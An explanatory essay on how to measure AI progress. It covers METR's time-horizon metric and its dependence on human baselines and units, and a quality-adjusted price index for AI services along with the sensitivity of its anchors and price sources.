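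METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can mark, such as code and mathematics, but less easily on choosing research questions. A programming task and a choice of research question that each take a person a working week can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

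### Whose time?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When METR's own engineers and its hired testers did the same maintenance tasks on METR's code, the engineers were about ten times as fast, because they didn't have to learn the code first.

A model's horizon depends heavily on whose working time is measured. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a hired tester 10 hours. If the engineers who maintain the code could do the same tasks in one hour, the model has a 10-hour horizon measured by the testers' time and a one-hour horizon measured by the engineers'. METR recommends reading its times as those of a new employee or a freelancer. If OpenAI and Google measured their tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, the different baseline could explain much of the gap that Naam found.

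The growth rate of time horizons depends less on who does the work than the horizons themselves do. If everyone took twice as long, every task length and therefore every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several versions of the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of them. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which for Opus 4.6 gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

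METR calculates a task's length by averaging only successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, its length is three hours. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If so, those tasks took less time than they would have taken the people who did the easy ones, which would make the doubling time look longer and progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this bias and asked METR for it.

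### Was one update bigger than all earlier progress?

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every minute of time horizon represented the same amount of capability, the 426 minutes gained between these two versions would be a greater advance than the 293 minutes gained in all of AI's earlier history. Critics of the time horizon consider this conclusion absurd, and it is surely false.

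The picture is quite different if we count doublings instead of minutes.

| Step | In minutes | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | 293 | 13.1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

Measured in doublings, the latest step is only about 9% of the total since GPT-2. Both columns describe the same measurements, and METR's data doesn't show which one is proportional to capability.

The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. When horizons are measured at an 80% success rate, the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the same problem arises whenever a quantity more than doubles, because the latest gain is then larger than the starting amount. If horizons keep doubling every few months, anyone who measures progress in minutes will repeatedly have to conclude that AI made most of its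 progress in the past few months.

METR's underlying test scores have grown much more steadily than its time horizons. The horizon has roughly doubled with each rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. A graph of scores therefore looks close to a straight line where a graph of horizons curves steeply upwards, although both come from the same test results.

One explanation for the difference is that human working time rises steeply with difficulty. A fluent speaker of Finnish might translate a sentence in 10 seconds, while a beginner with a dictionary needs 10 minutes. The beginner takes 60 times as long, but few people would say that the fluent speaker has 60 times as much linguistic ability. If working time generally multiplies with each step up in difficulty, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth in time horizons. The exponential curve would then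 partly reflect how human working time grows with difficulty, as well as how AI improves.

Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for the systems, without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

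GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes lies in that flat region, so a slightly better model could appear to have made a large jump. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than the original method did. Nguyen and Fithian argue that a doubling may represent a small advance in one part of the scale and a large one in another, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

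### The case for counting in hours

Defenders of time horizons reply that most benchmarks have a much worse problem with units. The designer of an ordinary benchmark decides how many questions to include at each level of difficulty, so an extra 10 points could reflect a broad improvement or a single new trick that solves many similar questions. People already use working time outside the test to plan projects and pay wages, so they can understand what it means for a model to do a two-hour task without knowing how a benchmark's designer assigned points.

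Hours also have a true zero, unlike points on the Epoch index or degrees Celsius, so ratios between them make sense. *Understanding AI* correctly says that GPT-5's figure of about three hours is 5,400 times GPT-2's two seconds. But this ratio compares how long people take to do the tasks, so it doesn't justify calling GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder", as *Understanding AI* suggests one could.

So the defence works for describing which jobs a model might take over, but not for measuring intelligence. It also doesn't settle which tasks to measure. Horizons in programming and law are both expressed in hours, but knowing a model's horizon in one field is little help in predicting its horizon in the other.

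The unit works best when the goal is fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast. This measures the time people saved directly, without converting a benchmark score or weighing one goal against another. But the experiment covers a single task, and the factor could easily be different for another.

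### Intelligence as local wealth

Some researchers compare measuring intelligence to measuring wealth. Money measures wealth fairly well within one country and one year, though it leaves out things like useful friends and future earnings. Comparing wealth across a century is much harder. An economist can adjust for inflation, but no amount of money could buy antibiotics in 1900, so there is no single correct answer to how rich a merchant of that time was by today's standards.

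On this analogy, intelligence may have units that work only locally. Among animals, the unit might be the number of neurons. It fails as a universal measure, since elephants have larger brains than people, but within the genus *Homo* larger brains have roughly gone with greater intelligence. Even there the evidence is thin, because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and we cannot test their intelligence. Among language models of similar design, the proposed local unit is the amount of computation used in training. If two developers use the same methods well and one uses ten times as much computation, that developer's model will usually be more capable.

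The amount of capability that a unit of training computation produces changes over time. If a new training method produces the same model with half the computation, comparing old and new models by computation alone will underestimate the new ones. Computation is also a poor measure of a model's usefulness, since OpenAI's contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of the much larger GPT-3.

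### A price index for AI services

Economists use price indexes to account for the changing value of money, and AI services need one too. A customer in 2026 may pay about the same for a million tokens as in 2025 but get a much better model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses such an index to estimate how fast prices fell for models of constant quality. The first version of the index appeared in August 2026, and a revision in November changed its main result.

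There are two common ways to build such an index. A *matched-model* index follows the price of each model from month to month and averages the changes. It misses improvements that arrive as new products, because a new model has no earlier price to compare with. A *hedonic* index instead estimates how price depends on quality, then asks how much the price of a given quality has changed. Zhu's version used the formula

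log(price) = α + β × capability + δ<sub>month</sub> + error

where β is how much more a more capable model costs, and δ is the change in price from month to month at constant capability. Each estimate covered 13 months of data, and Zhu moved this window forward one month at a time so that β could change.

Suppose a model costs $10 in both January and December, and an extra unit of capability normally doubles the price. In December, a new model with one more unit of capability also goes on sale for $10. The matched-model index shows no change. At January's prices, the new model would have cost $20, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by half. Averaging the two models' price changes on a logarithmic scale gives a fall of 29%.

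For the real index, Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. Zhu measured capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a formula much like the Epoch index's. Between January 2025 and July 2026, quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year.

The fall came entirely from better models, since the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

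### Same ranking, different rate

The problems of the capability scale also affect Zhu's index. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of them for measurement invariance, and six of those worked differently for models released in different years. Leaked test questions are a likely reason, though not the only possible one.

When Zhu removed those six anchors and estimated capability again, the ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. The estimated yearly fall in price changed much more. It went from about 59% to 32% when the capability estimates were treated as exact, and from 40% to 29% under Zhu's main method, which allows for error in those estimates.

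This is unusually clear evidence that two scales can rank models in almost the same order and still give different gaps between them. A quality-adjusted price index depends on the size of those gaps.

The November revision shows that the result is also sensitive to the source of the prices. The first version reported a fall of about 52% a year, but it included August 2026, when Zhu had switched from archived pages to live prices. The switch caused part of the apparent fall. Among models present in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The revised index therefore ends in July.

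Zhu also withdrew an earlier finding about the price of a completed task. A model that reasons at length may use many more tokens on the same task. If the price per token halves but the number of tokens triples, the task costs 50% more. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. In the revised paper, Zhu therefore can't determine whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell.

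Other researchers have tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. Zhu cites one study in which that price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Such estimates apply to a buyer with one particular requirement, while Zhu's index is meant to describe the whole market.

### Does price measure ability or demand?

Price alone is a poor measure of AI progress. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of models on sale rose by about one and a half standard deviations on Zhu's scale, but their average list price rose by only about 7% a year. Competition held prices down, because new models usually cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

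Arithmetic shows the same thing over a longer period. Companies once paid clerks to do long calculations by hand. Computers now multiply far better than any clerk, yet they do these calculations for almost nothing because the ability has become plentiful.

Zhu does not treat list prices as a measure of value or cost, because some customers get discounts and some companies may sell below cost to win market share. The extra price of a more capable model also changed over time. With all ten anchors and no allowance for error, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the first 13-month window and 1.9 times as much in the last. Without the six suspect anchors, the figure rose from 1.3 to 1.6. It is therefore unclear whether the extra price customers paid for capability rose or fell.

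Money is more promising as a way to weight goals. Customers' spending on translation, programming and other services shows how much those services matter to them, and the weights come from many people's choices rather than one evaluator's opinion. Zhu's main index has no such weights, because the public data don't show how much people spent on each model. In a separate analysis of 56 models in 2025, weighting by use raised the estimated annual price decline from about 86% to 95%.

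Weights based on spending reflect demand, which depends on income as well as need. A drug company can pay more for help with a treatment for baldness than poor patients can pay for help with malaria, so spending could give more weight to baldness. The weights would also shift whenever fashions or incomes changed, even if every AI system stayed the same.
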